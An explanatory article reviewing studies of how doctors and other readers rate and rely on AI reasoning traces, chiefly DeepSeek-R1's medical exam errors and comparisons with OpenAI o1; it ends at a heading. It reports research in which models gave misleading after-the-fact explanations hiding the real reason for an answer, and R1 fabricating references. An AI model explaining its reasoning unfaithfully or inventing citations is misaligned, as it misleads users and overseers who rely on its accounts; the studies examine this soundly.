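# How Doctors, Mathematicians and Programmers Judge the Reasoning of AI Models

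## Reasoning traces, expertise and the measures of trust

A reasoning model is a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released one called o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed within months with DeepSeek-R1. The working reads much like a person thinking aloud, as the model tries an approach, drops it, checks a sum and starts again.

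People use a model's reasoning to decide whether to believe its answer. A doctor can look for the point where the model ruled out a diagnosis, and a mathematician can look for a case it forgot. During 2025 and 2026, researchers showed model reasoning to clinicians, mathematicians, programmers and people without relevant training, and recorded how they rated it or what they did with the answer. The results are evidence on whether expertise protects a reader from persuasive but wrong reasoning, and on how experts' trust differs from that of other people. Here, an expert is a person with professional training in the subject of the task, and a lay reader is anyone without it, so a cardiologist who reads a proof counts as a lay reader.

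### What a reader can see

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for R1-Zero, a first version of the model. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the output put the reasoning in one marked-off block and the answer in another. Nothing constrained what the model wrote inside the reasoning block. During training, the responses grew longer, and the score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In one sample the model breaks off a derivation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and begins again.

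R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, the DeepSeek team trained the final R1 on several thousand examples written in a conversational, human-like style before further reinforcement learning. The friendly tone of R1's traces comes partly from this training, which is a reason to be cautious about taking it as a sign of careful thought.

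From here on, "reasoning trace" means this intermediate text in full and unedited. Readers can see the trace with DeepSeek's models, because the interface documented in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns it alongside the answer. They can also see it with most models that anyone may download and run. OpenAI has published such models under the name gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software should pass on their traces and notes that the models OpenAI hosts itself do not provide them.

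Most commercial products show a trace summary, a shortened and rewritten version of the raw text. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, states that the company does not expose the raw text and provides a summary only on request. Anthropic's equivalent guide for the Claude models, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, which newer Claude models hide unless the developer asks for it. Google describes the summaries for its Gemini models as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". Developers complained when Google moved Gemini to summaries. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported the reply of Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app anyway. If he was right, experiments that make lay people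 read a trace put them in a situation that rarely occurs in ordinary use.

A step-by-step explanation is reasoning that a model writes in its visible answer when asked. A model can produce one without special training for reasoning, in response to a request as short as "Let's think step by step". It is not a reasoning trace. In some experiments, a second model writes the explanation after the answer exists. Several of the best experiments with experts used such explanations or finished proofs, and their results may not carry over to raw traces, which are longer, messier and full of abandoned attempts.

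### Whether a trace shows how the answer came about

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid when its steps support the conclusion. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the two because a faithful trace can still record a mistake. Training guarantees neither property, although it is natural to read a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a reward for right answers favours any text that helps to produce them, whether or not that text is a sound derivation.

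Recent evidence on the faithfulness of reasoning traces is mixed. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models as though the model had written them. One ruled Einstein out of a list of great scientists because he was human and the writer hated humans. The expected name appeared in over 99% of lists without the insertion, but in only 26% of R1's lists and about 8% of the Qwen models' lists with it, so the trace steered the answer. When asked why the name was missing, R1 gave the inserted reason in 5% of cases, and the Qwen models did so in 1% and 18%. A milder, more respectable reason appeared more often (35% for R1). The test differed from a diagnosis, since the questions were matters of opinion and the sentences were planted, but the result suggests that a model's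 later explanation is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer than the trace itself.

A reasoning trace is also an incomplete guide to how the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared, in nine open models, the point at which the model's internal state had fixed the answer with the point at which the answer appeared in the text. The two often differed, most commonly because the reasoning continued after the answer was settled. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered by cutting the trace off at that step, letting the model finish fifty times, and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wondered in two similar sentences whether it had made an error. The first had no effect, but the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised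 the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. When the team asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered, the better ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. The study used language models as judges and traces from small models, so it remains open how well a mathematician would do.

*Lie to Me* (2026), however, describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. That test used only one kind of planted hint and one multiple-choice exam.

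How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the trace. A mathematician who checks every line of a proof can ignore how the model produced it, since that doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. A doctor who is reassured because the trace mentions a dangerous drug interaction is in a weaker position, since the mention may have had no effect on the recommendation.

### Rating, trust and reliance

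Studies of readers measure ratings, trust and reliance, which are easily confused. A rating is a score for the text itself, such as for its coherence or helpfulness. Trust is a reader's stated belief that the output is right or the system dependable. Reliance is what the reader does with the answer, whether adopting, changing or rejecting it. *On the need to rethink trust in AI assistants for software development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2026) reviews software engineering research and finds that articles rarely define trust, and that those on AI assistants tend to equate it with how likely a programmer is to accept generated content. But a programmer may accept code she distrusts because she expects the tests to catch any faults, and a doctor may trust a system and still order his own scan.

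In one study, a high rating for a reasoning trace's helpfulness was also no sign that the reader had judged the answer correctly. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, half of which the model had got wrong. When participants found R1's trace helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were right. When they found the trace unhelpful, 67% were right. Each group had only 25 people, and muddled traces may simply be more common with wrong answers.

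Three measures describe reliance more exactly. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that readers adopt. False trust, as Palod and colleagues calculate it, is the share of wrong answers among those a reader judged correct. Discrimination is how much more often a reader accepts right answers than wrong ones.

- over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown
- false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted
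- discrimination = (right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown) − (wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown)

In an experiment where the only task is to call an answer right or wrong, calling it right counts as accepting it.

An invented example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong. One reader judges them from the answers alone, and a second, equally knowledgeable reader also sees the model's reasoning.

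| | Answers alone | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 50) | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | 20 | 30 |
| All answers accepted | 50% | 70% |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 60% |
| False trust | 40% | 43% |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points |

The second reader accepts 20 more answers than the first, ten right and ten wrong. A study that equated trust with acceptance would report a large gain in trust, but her discrimination is no better, since both readers judge 60 of the 100 answers correctly. False trust barely changes because she also accepts more right answers, while the over-reliance rate rises by half.

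Now suppose the model is right 90 times in 100, and both readers accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The first reader still judges 60 answers correctly, but the second now judges 76 correctly, and her false trust is only 8%. She is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones; she scores higher because she accepts more answers and the model is usually right. This is why Palod and colleagues fixed the share of wrong answers at half, and why accuracy figures from studies with different shares are not comparable. If readers see only wrong answers, researchers cannot tell whether those who reject them are discerning or suspicious of everything.

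### How expertise might protect, and how it might fail

The simplest way for experts to catch a model's mistake is to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. They can often do this, and then the model's reasoning hardly matters. But it works best on the problems where they need the model least. The ability to spot a bad step in an argument they could not have produced themselves would be more useful, as when a referee finds a gap in a proof he would never have thought of. They can do this only if the bad step appears in the text they read. A summary may have left it out, and an explanation written after the answer may never have included it.

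Most experiments mix the two abilities. Palod and colleagues tried to exclude the first by choosing people who knew enough to follow the problems but not enough to solve them. They also recorded how familiar each participant was with each problem.

Professional training could also fail to help, or even make matters worse. Palod and colleagues suspect that readers recognise the phrases of ordinary problem-solving and infer that the answer must be sound, though they did not test this. If they are right, experts may be more easily misled than novices. A list of possible diagnoses worded as a colleague would word it may reassure a doctor, while a reader with no medical background may find every explanation equally hard to follow.

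The other danger is that traces take too long to read. According to OpenAI, a model may generate anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, each a word or part of one. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) found averages of roughly 3,800 to 4,800 tokens for three open models, including R1, and between 16% and 31% of the steps nearly repeated an earlier one. A trace of that length is something like 3,000 words and takes more than ten minutes to read, before any checking. A doctor between patients rarely has that long. She will probably skim the trace, and may then feel that she has checked it when she has not. Even if she knows enough to recognise an error, she will miss it if she skips the line that contains it. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation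 bias.

Evidence has to settle which of these effects is stronger, but the studies differ so much in design that we need to ask of each one who read what, whether they knew the right answer, and whether they gave a rating or made a decision. Readers' training matters, since medical students and consultants are not interchangeable, and so does whether they read raw traces, summaries, explanations or proofs. Knowing the right answer changes the task. A specialist who scores a trace with the correct diagnosis in front of her is checking it against that diagnosis, so her scores cannot show whether the same trace would have misled her on the ward. Even when readers don't know the answer, a mistaken score for coherence has no consequences for them, whereas a decision to adopt the model's diagnosis can later be judged right or wrong.

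## A clinician reads DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) had a clinician read raw reasoning traces alongside the correct answers, which makes mistakes easiest to find. They gave DeepSeek-R1 100 randomly chosen questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. A typical question describes a patient and offers four options. They told the model to reply with only a letter, so all of its reasoning was in the trace. The model answered 93 questions correctly.

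Sanian Akbar, the author who practises medicine, then reviewed the reasoning behind the seven wrong answers and compared it with good medical practice. The other two authors, who work in speech research and speech and language pathology, analysed the model's performance and sorted its mistakes into types.

A 93% exam score doesn't show that the model reasoned well on 93% of the questions, because many exam questions test memory. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) used a classifier to sort the questions in 11 medical and biomedical test sets, and found that only 32.8% required complex reasoning. That figure covers all the sets together, so MedQA's share may differ. When a model can recall the answer, a well-argued trace adds little evidence that it could have worked the answer out.

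### Two errors, step by step

One question concerned a 68-year-old man with leg pain. A closely matching question on the exam revision site Medbullets may be the same one. In that version, the pain began suddenly while the man was walking. He has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. His left leg is cold and pale, with little feeling and hardly any strength, and the examinee must give the best next step.

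In the trace, the model identified acute limb ischaemia, a sudden loss of blood supply to the leg, and named the irregular heartbeat as a likely source of the clot. It applied the Rutherford classification, which grades how badly the lack of blood threatens a limb. It then compared surgery with thrombolysis, the use of drugs to dissolve a clot, and chose surgery to remove the clot after concluding that the leg was in immediate danger.

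The correct option was a heparin drip. Heparin slows clotting, which helps stop the blockage growing while the hospital prepares for further treatment. Akbar criticized the model for picking the definitive treatment and skipping the step before it. Planning for surgery was reasonable. In a similar practice question from the American Medical Association, the right answer is to start heparin and prepare the patient for surgery, and surgery alone is a wrong option. Moëll and colleagues rated the error as high risk because the patient can lose his leg within hours if the clot grows.

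The diagnosis and the sense of urgency are right, but the model got the order of two treatments wrong. A lay reader would almost certainly miss this, because noticing it requires knowing that heparin comes first. The trace also contained the false claim that doctors must not use thrombolysis when a clot has travelled from elsewhere in the body. A specialist could have spotted that error, but correcting it would not have led the model to heparin.

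The other question concerned a 48-year-old woman whose skin blistered in sunlight and whose urine was dark. The model correctly diagnosed porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease in which a liver enzyme works poorly and light-sensitive substances called porphyrins build up. Iron makes this worse, so doctors often treat the disease with phlebotomy, drawing blood at intervals until the body's iron stores run down. A low dose of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine also works. The model described both treatments and sensibly rejected a liver transplant. It then chose the drug, largely because the woman had a normal level of ferritin, a blood protein that indicates how much iron the body is storing.

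Akbar objected that phlebotomy can bring about remission even when iron stores are normal, and that doctors turn to hydroxychloroquine when a patient can't tolerate phlebotomy. R1's reasoning sounds logical, because if iron drives the disease, there seems little point in drawing blood from a patient whose iron is normal. But an article on the medical news site MDedge gives a target ferritin level of 20 nanograms per millilitre, which is near the bottom of the normal range, so a patient with a normal level may still have plenty of iron to lose.

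However, another clinician might not have called this answer an error. *Low-dose hydroxychloroquine is as effective as phlebotomy* (2012) based that conclusion on a pilot study of 48 patients. In a talk reported by The Hospitalist, the clinician Karp Leaf also described the low dose as effective, with remission in about six months, although the patient she discussed had phlebotomy. Even Moëll and colleagues call the drug an "alternative first line treatment" in the passage where they mark the model down for choosing it. The exam key allowed only one answer, and the study had no second clinician to question it.

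### The other five errors

- A three-week-old baby was vomiting bile, and the model answered that part of the bowel had never opened, although such a complete blockage would have shown itself much earlier and the real cause was a malformed pancreas.
- For a 58-year-old woman with respiratory failure after surgery, the model leaned at first towards a blood clot, which was correct, but then chose pulmonary hypertension because of scarring in an artery wall.
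- In a biochemistry question, the model correctly identified the enzyme hexokinase but was wrong about its maximum working speed.
- A five-week-old baby born early had a heart murmur because a blood vessel had not closed after birth, and the model chose surgery because it wrongly thought the baby too old for indomethacin, a drug that doctors would try first.
- A 53-year-old woman had flushing from niacin, which she took for her cholesterol, and the model replaced the niacin when ibuprofen would have controlled the flushing.

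In the cases of the leg, the porphyria, the murmur and the flushing, the model made the right diagnosis but chose the wrong treatment. A doctor who checked only the diagnosis would have missed all four errors.

Moëll and colleagues find the errors encouraging. They think the model's mistakes resemble those of a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient, rather than those of an untrained person guessing on a test, and that better training should reduce them. That may be a fair assessment of the model's knowledge, but it makes it harder for a doctor to decide whether to trust an answer, because mistakes that a competent colleague might make are much harder to notice than absurd ones.

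The layout of the trace also does little to show whether an answer is right. In a correct answer about a pregnant woman with a bladder infection, the model reviewed the antibiotic options and chose nitrofurantoin, giving a reason for rejecting each of the others. The porphyria trace follows the same pattern.

### When the trace was right and the answer was wrong

The case of the vomiting baby differs from the rest because the model's trace settled on the correct option, the malformed pancreas, but the model returned the letter for the blocked bowel. This happened once in 100 questions. Moëll and colleagues conclude that clinicians should see the reasoning as well as the answer, since the trace could have led a doctor to the right diagnosis where the letter alone would have misled. They count R1's visible traces as an advantage over OpenAI's models, which hide theirs.

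The recommendation is reasonable for that case, but the other six are evidence against it. In those, the reasoning supported the wrong answer or drifted towards it, so a doctor who read the trace would have seen an argument for the mistake. Whether showing the trace does more good than harm depends on how often each situation arises and how readers respond.

The paper's account of the baby's case also contradicts itself. It attributes the error to anchoring bias, the habit of fixing on a first idea and neglecting evidence against it, and says the model fixed on the blocked bowel. But a model that had done so would not have settled on the pancreas in its trace. Similarly, Akbar's analysis credits the model with ruling out rare tumours as the cause of the woman's flushing, but a later part of the paper faults the model for blaming them.

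These may be slips in writing, but they are also the kind of mistake one would expect from readers who already know that the answer is wrong. They will search the trace for a flaw that could have produced the answer, and they will usually find one if the trace is long and full of abandoned ideas.

### Longer traces and wrong answers

Moëll and colleagues found that R1's wrong answers came with longer traces. These averaged 8,118 characters, or very roughly 1,350 words, against 3,648 characters for correct answers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.032). They suggest that a trace under 5,000 characters is a sign of a reliable answer, and that software could show clinicians the length or automatically rerun questions that produce long traces.

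The idea is appealing because a busy doctor could use it without reading the trace. But it rests on only seven wrong answers, and their traces varied widely in length, so one or two very long ones could account for much of the gap. The team also chose the 5,000-character limit after looking at these 100 answers and did not test it on new questions. The limit would flag many correct answers too. The paper doesn't report how many correct traces exceeded it, but a rough estimate from their average length and spread is that about a fifth of the 93 did. If so, most traces over the limit would have led to the right answer, even if all seven wrong traces were over it.

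A long trace may also just indicate that a question is hard. Harder questions probably produce both longer traces and more mistakes. If so, a doctor learns from the length that she should take care, which she may already know from her patient.

Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*. They tested R1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 162 medical scenarios, once with answer options and once without, and found that wrong answers typically came with longer chains of reasoning. In one surgical question, R1 produced 56 steps, some of them contradictory, before reaching a wrong conclusion. The evidence is weaker than it seems because the prompts asked for reasoning in the visible answer and the team counted the steps there, so they appear to have measured step-by-step explanations rather than the reasoning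 that precedes an answer. They also ran no statistical test on the step counts, and the paper gives two different averages for R1, 13.1 steps in the abstract and 10.7 in the results.

### Reviewing with the answer known

Akbar's reading shows what kinds of mistake a fluent medical trace can contain, but not whether a clinician would have noticed them, because Akbar knew before starting that all seven answers were wrong and which options were correct. A doctor who accepted all 100 answers without reading the traces would have had a false trust of only 7% but an over-reliance rate of 100%. The study can't estimate either measure for a doctor who does read the traces, because nobody in it had to accept or reject an answer.

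The paper also gives little detail about the correct answers, since it concentrates on the failures. Moëll and colleagues state that the reasoning behind the correct answers was sound, but they describe only one such case in detail and list the strengths and weaknesses of three more. They give no score for the other 89, so readers can't tell how often the model reached the right option through a false step. That matters to a doctor, because a false step that does no harm with one patient may lead to the wrong treatment for the next.

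A small follow-up test has the same weakness. Moëll and colleagues gave the seven questions DeepSeek-R1 got wrong to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without special training for reasoning, and asked it to reason before answering. A physician scored its explanations on three criteria, such as whether the model followed guidelines in choosing a treatment. GPT-4o answered six questions correctly, and its explanations for those six met all three criteria. Its explanation for the niacin case, which it got wrong, did not. Perhaps good reasoning and right answers went together, or perhaps the physician rated the reasoning higher because the answer was right. The paper doesn't mention hiding the correct answers from the physician, and with only seven cases it would be hard to tell which anyway.

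The study also relied on a single clinical reader. Its authors acknowledge this and recommend using at least three independent clinicians and measuring how far they agree. Weak designs are common in this area. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a review of 353 studies, rated only 24 of them as high in methodological quality. Some other teams have asked several specialists to score R1's reasoning, but those specialists may still have known the correct answers.

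Jacqueline You, in *Peer Review of “The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3”* (2026), pointed out that R1 "may get the right diagnosis but may have incorrect reasoning", and that readers of the manuscript by Bajwa and colleagues could not tell when this had happened. Bajwa and colleagues, in their *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* (2026), called this an excellent point and replied that, within the scope of the study, they had been unable to assess specific reasoning steps beyond accuracy. The published paper sorts errors into types, including circular logic and missing alternatives, but only for answers already marked wrong.

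They also removed outside experts' opinions when they merged two manuscripts into one. In another peer review of the paper, Kejriwal (2026) reports that an earlier version put R1's accuracy at 95.1%, after subject experts had reconciled 23 questions. The published figure, which leaves out the experts' opinions, is 86.4% for questions with answer options. The difference is about 14 of the 162 answers, which suggests that the experts had accepted a good many answers that the key marks wrong. The clinicians on the author team similarly judged that 17 of Gemini's 18 errors on questions without options were clinically reasonable answers that didn't match the key.

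## Specialists score DeepSeek-R1 against OpenAI o1

Akbar reviewed R1's exam mistakes knowing which model had made them. Other teams have given doctors the output of two models without telling them which was which. *Punching Above Its Weight* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) did this with R1 and OpenAI's o1, the successor to o1-preview. The researchers wrote 20 questions on pancreatic cancer from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. In February 2025 they asked both models each question through the public websites, telling the model to act as an experienced specialist and answer briefly and in line with the guidelines.

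### Equal answers, unequal reasoning

Two pancreatic surgeons scored the answers. Two other physicians, who had expertise in generative AI, scored the reasoning without seeing the questions or answers. The paper doesn't give their medical specialty. All four used Likert scales from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). For logical coherence, a 5 meant the reasoning moved step by step with no gaps, and a 3 meant the reader had to infer missing steps. For error handling, a 5 meant the reasoning had almost no errors and the model had corrected any small ones along the way.

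| Scale | Raters | o1 (median) | DeepSeek-R1 (median) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Pancreatic surgeons | 5 | 5 | 0.527 |
| Safety | Pancreatic surgeons | 5 | 5 | 0.285 |
| Comprehensiveness | Pancreatic surgeons | 4.5 | 5 | 0.015 |
| Logical coherence | Physicians with AI expertise | 4 | 5 | below 0.001 |
| Error handling | Physicians with AI expertise | 4 | 5 | below 0.001 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equal. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The surgeons found no significant difference in accuracy or safety, and each model answered 14 of the 20 questions completely correctly. But R1 received full marks on both reasoning scales for 15 questions (75%), and o1 for only one (5%).

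The two models did not differ clearly in accuracy, though one would expect o1's answers to be worse if it had reasoned that much worse. It did make two mistakes that R1 avoided. One answer was entirely wrong, and in another it said that doctors could consider irreversible electroporation, which kills tumour cells with electric pulses, although the NCCN does not recommend it for locally advanced disease. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison on paediatric questions in which o1 was more accurate, with 92.8% correct against 87.0% for R1.

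The surgeons gave both models 2 or less for accuracy on two questions, yet R1's reasoning never scored below 4 on either scale. On one of these questions, both models wrongly stated that the drug adagrasib is not indicated for pancreatic cancer with a mutation called KRAS G12C. The NCCN has recommended it as a later treatment for such patients since March 2023. R1's reasoning still scored at least 4 for error handling, the level for minor errors that do not seriously undermine the explanation. The raters had no question or answer to check the reasoning against, and an outdated fact is hard to spot in otherwise coherent reasoning.

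The other question was about FOLFIRINOX, a combination of chemotherapy drugs, for patients whose cancer had spread after surgery and a first course of the drugs. The guidelines recommend switching drugs if the spread appears within six months of the end of treatment, but allow the same drugs again if it appears later. o1 overlooked the timing. R1 noted that a late recurrence might mean the tumour was still sensitive to the first treatment, but advised against repeating it. Both models gave the same wrong advice, though a scorer could fairly credit R1's reasoning for raising the point.

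### A trace against a summary

The raters read R1's reasoning trace, but they had at most a summary of o1's because OpenAI hid the full trace.

Because of this difference, o1 could have lost marks on two scales even if it reasoned as well as R1 or better. The coherence scale took marks off for missing steps, and a summary leaves steps out. The error-handling scale gave credit for mistakes that the model noticed and corrected, but a summary may omit both the mistake and the correction.

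Li and colleagues name the hidden reasoning as one possible cause of o1's lower scores, and the readable examples in R1's training as another. Even so, they conclude that R1 has "superior competence in the reasoning process", and suggest that o1 may reach right answers by some non-linear route that people can't read. A simpler explanation is that o1 may have written out steps that the raters never saw. The scores show that R1's displayed reasoning was easier to follow than o1's. This is useful to a doctor choosing between the two products, because she will see what the raters saw, but it is poor evidence about which model reasons better.

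The team could have measured the effect of disclosure by asking another model to summarise R1's traces and having the physicians score those summaries too. Hiding the models' names was also a weak safeguard, because a long trace with backtracking looks very different from a tidy summary, and physicians who know generative AI could probably tell them apart.

Doctors sometimes prefer a summary to a fuller text. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a model take the roles of specialists and debate a diagnosis. Two physicians read 12 pairs of texts, each with a summary of such a debate and an ordinary step-by-step explanation of the same case, and chose the one that gave them more confidence. They chose the summary in 66.7% of cases and the explanation in 16.7%, and described the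 explanations as wordy and repetitive. They also found factual errors in 37.5% of the summaries. Both physicians co-wrote the paper, and the texts came from two small open models, so their preference is weak evidence. It does suggest that doctors may favour the better organised text, even if it shows less of the model's working.

Length and format could also have helped R1 with the surgeons, who scored only the answers. R1's answers had a median of 544 characters against 248 for o1, and the surgeons preferred R1 only on comprehensiveness. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two newer models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same clinical questions. An automated grader scored the answers against checklists written by physicians. Longer answers have more chances to mention items on a checklist,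 and the scores rose with length for both models.

But DeepSeek's advantage can also appear when answers are short and no reasoning trace is available. Urda-Cîmpean, Leucuța and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Diagnostic Capabilities of Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, with GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, limiting answers to 50 words. Two medical experts, who did not know which model had written each answer, gave DeepSeek-V3 the highest scores on all five criteria. DeepSeek-V3 may have given better answers. The experts may also have found its answers easier to mark, because it tended to open with a short statement followed by bullet points, while the other models wrote continuous prose.

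### Ratings of finished essays

A comparison in neuroradiology (the use of scans to diagnose diseases of the brain and nerves) avoids the disclosure problem because the raters scored only finished texts. In *Open-source versus proprietary large language models for academic writing in medicine*, Eminovic, Levita and colleagues (2026) asked R1 and o1 for five essays and five short answers with references. A neuroradiologist and a third-year radiology resident scored the texts on 14 criteria without knowing which model had written them. R1 averaged 3.23 out of 5 and o1 averaged 3.02 (p = 0.021). R1 also scored significantly higher on four criteria, including depth of reasoning.

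None of those four differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If two models were equal on everything, each test would still have a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05. Over 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The Holm correction, which Eminovic and colleagues used, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first result above 0.05 and treats that difference and all the remaining ones as not significant. The smallest p-value, 0.015 for depth of reasoning, becomes 0.21 when multiplied by 14, so the procedure stops at the first step.

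This doesn't prove that the models were equal, because a study with ten tasks can detect only large differences. R1 scored higher on depth of reasoning in every task where the two scores differed, and its overall average was clearly higher in five of the ten tasks, while o1's was clearly higher in none. A small advantage for R1 is therefore plausible. It would be much smaller than the one the pancreatic study found for reasoning, although the two studies also used different tasks and scales.

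The references are a better test of whether the scores reflected substance. R1 scored higher than o1 for integrating evidence, one of the four criteria. But when Eminovic and colleagues looked up the references, they found that 36.7% of R1's were fabrications whose identifiers led to unrelated publications, compared with 2.6% of o1's. o1 was hardly more dependable, since they could not locate 64.1% of its references, and only about a fifth of either model's references were fully correct. The raters marked both models down for citation accuracy, giving R1 1.90 and o1 2.30, but they apparently judged the use of evidence separately, so R1 got credit for evidence that often did not exist.

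In the pancreatic study, Li and colleagues report that they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero for both models. Eminovic and colleagues, who used the same two websites five days later, state that users could not change that setting. The scores probably depend little on the temperature, but Li and colleagues may not have described their method accurately throughout.

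### Three doctors diagnose with R1's help

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether doctors diagnose more accurately with a model's help. The team had built Deep-DxSearch, a medical language model that looks up disease guidelines, similar past patients and research papers before it suggests a diagnosis. Three physicians, with six, eight and more than ten years of experience, diagnosed 150 cases from medical records. Their average accuracy was 45.6% unaided, 60.9% with R1 and 69.1% with Deep-DxSearch.

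The 15-point gain with R1 is substantial, and it is stronger evidence of usefulness than any score for coherence. The paper reports only overall accuracy, not how often the physicians gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. They may have done more than copy R1's answers, because when the team tested the models alone, R1's first choice was right in only 23.0% of common-disease cases and 34.0% of rare ones, well below what the physicians achieved with its help. But those tests used more cases, and Zheng and colleagues don't say whether the physicians could name several diagnoses, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

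Some of the gain may also come from seeing a case twice. Each physician seems to have diagnosed the same cases with and without help. The team randomised the order of assistance, but it is unclear whether this included the unaided attempt. If the unaided attempt always came first, the physicians had already spent time thinking about each case before they got help.

The three physicians also scored the two systems from 1 to 5, giving Deep-DxSearch 4.2 for transparency of reasoning and R1 3.3. The scale favoured Deep-DxSearch because a high score required a chain of evidence that led to verifiable sources. Deep-DxSearch retrieves such sources, whereas a model working from memory doesn't provide any, however clear its reasoning. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether the physicians saw R1's trace or only its answer, so the 3.3 may not be a score for the trace.

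R1 scored higher on time efficiency, however, with 4.0 to Deep-DxSearch's 2.0. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the time needed to review the retrieved evidence. But their scale rated how fast the system responded, with low scores for more than 30 seconds and high scores for less than 20, and Deep-DxSearch took about 32 seconds on average. The scores therefore don't measure how long a doctor needs to read the reasoning.

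With only three readers, one physician who liked the system could shift the averages noticeably. The team that built Deep-DxSearch also designed the scales, and the paper describes no attempt to hide which system was which. Raters in this literature often prefer the developers' own system. You and colleagues found this preference, and *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians preferred its model's explanations. These systems may well be better, but the claim would be more convincing if raters from outside the team scored unlabelled texts.

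### Whether raters agree with each other

If two doctors read the same reasoning and give it different scores, an average of their scores means little. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two raters agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce. If they agree on 80% of texts when chance alone would produce 50%, their kappa is 0.6.

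In the pancreatic study, kappa was 0.813 for the surgeons' scores of the answers and 0.624 for the scores of the reasoning. The lower figure is respectable, but it covers both models together. If both physicians preferred the look of R1's traces, they would agree that R1 deserved higher scores even if neither could tell good reasoning from bad. The paper doesn't give kappa separately for each model's texts, which would be more informative.

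The radiologists agreed much less. Eminovic and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, a similar measure for numerical scores, and it was 0.466 overall. On the four criteria where R1 had seemed ahead, agreement ranged from 0.477 for subtlety of argument down to 0.035 for integrating evidence, which is almost no agreement. Agreement was highest, at 0.807, for citation accuracy, which a rater can check by looking up the reference. The two radiologists had written the criteria themselves, so unfamiliarity with the scales can't explain their disagreement about reasoning.

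Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with a newer model and many more judgements. Three physicians who had not helped to write the checklists read DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to 159 questions built on real laboratory reports, and decided whether each of 1,296 checklist items had been met. Their mean kappa was 0.81, but it fell to between 0.48 and 0.69, depending on the physician, for items about whether the model had applied medical evidence correctly to the patient. The physicians read answers rather than traces, but much of what a doctor would want to check in a trace is how the model applies evidence to a patient.

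Zheng and colleagues report the highest agreement of all, from 95.5% to 99.7%, when three physicians rated the complete reasoning of Deep-DxSearch on another 110 cases. They measured how often one physician gave a positive rating (3 or 4 out of 4) to a case that another had rated positively. This measure doesn't correct for chance, so two raters who each approved 95% of cases at random would score about 95%.

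The physicians called 99.3% of the individual reasoning steps valid or helpful, but they gave only 59.1% of the complete texts the top score for correctness, which required the right diagnosis to come first. Although they had the correct diagnoses in front of them, their verdicts on single steps gave little indication of which cases would end with the right diagnosis first.

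## Radiologists diagnose with step-by-step explanations

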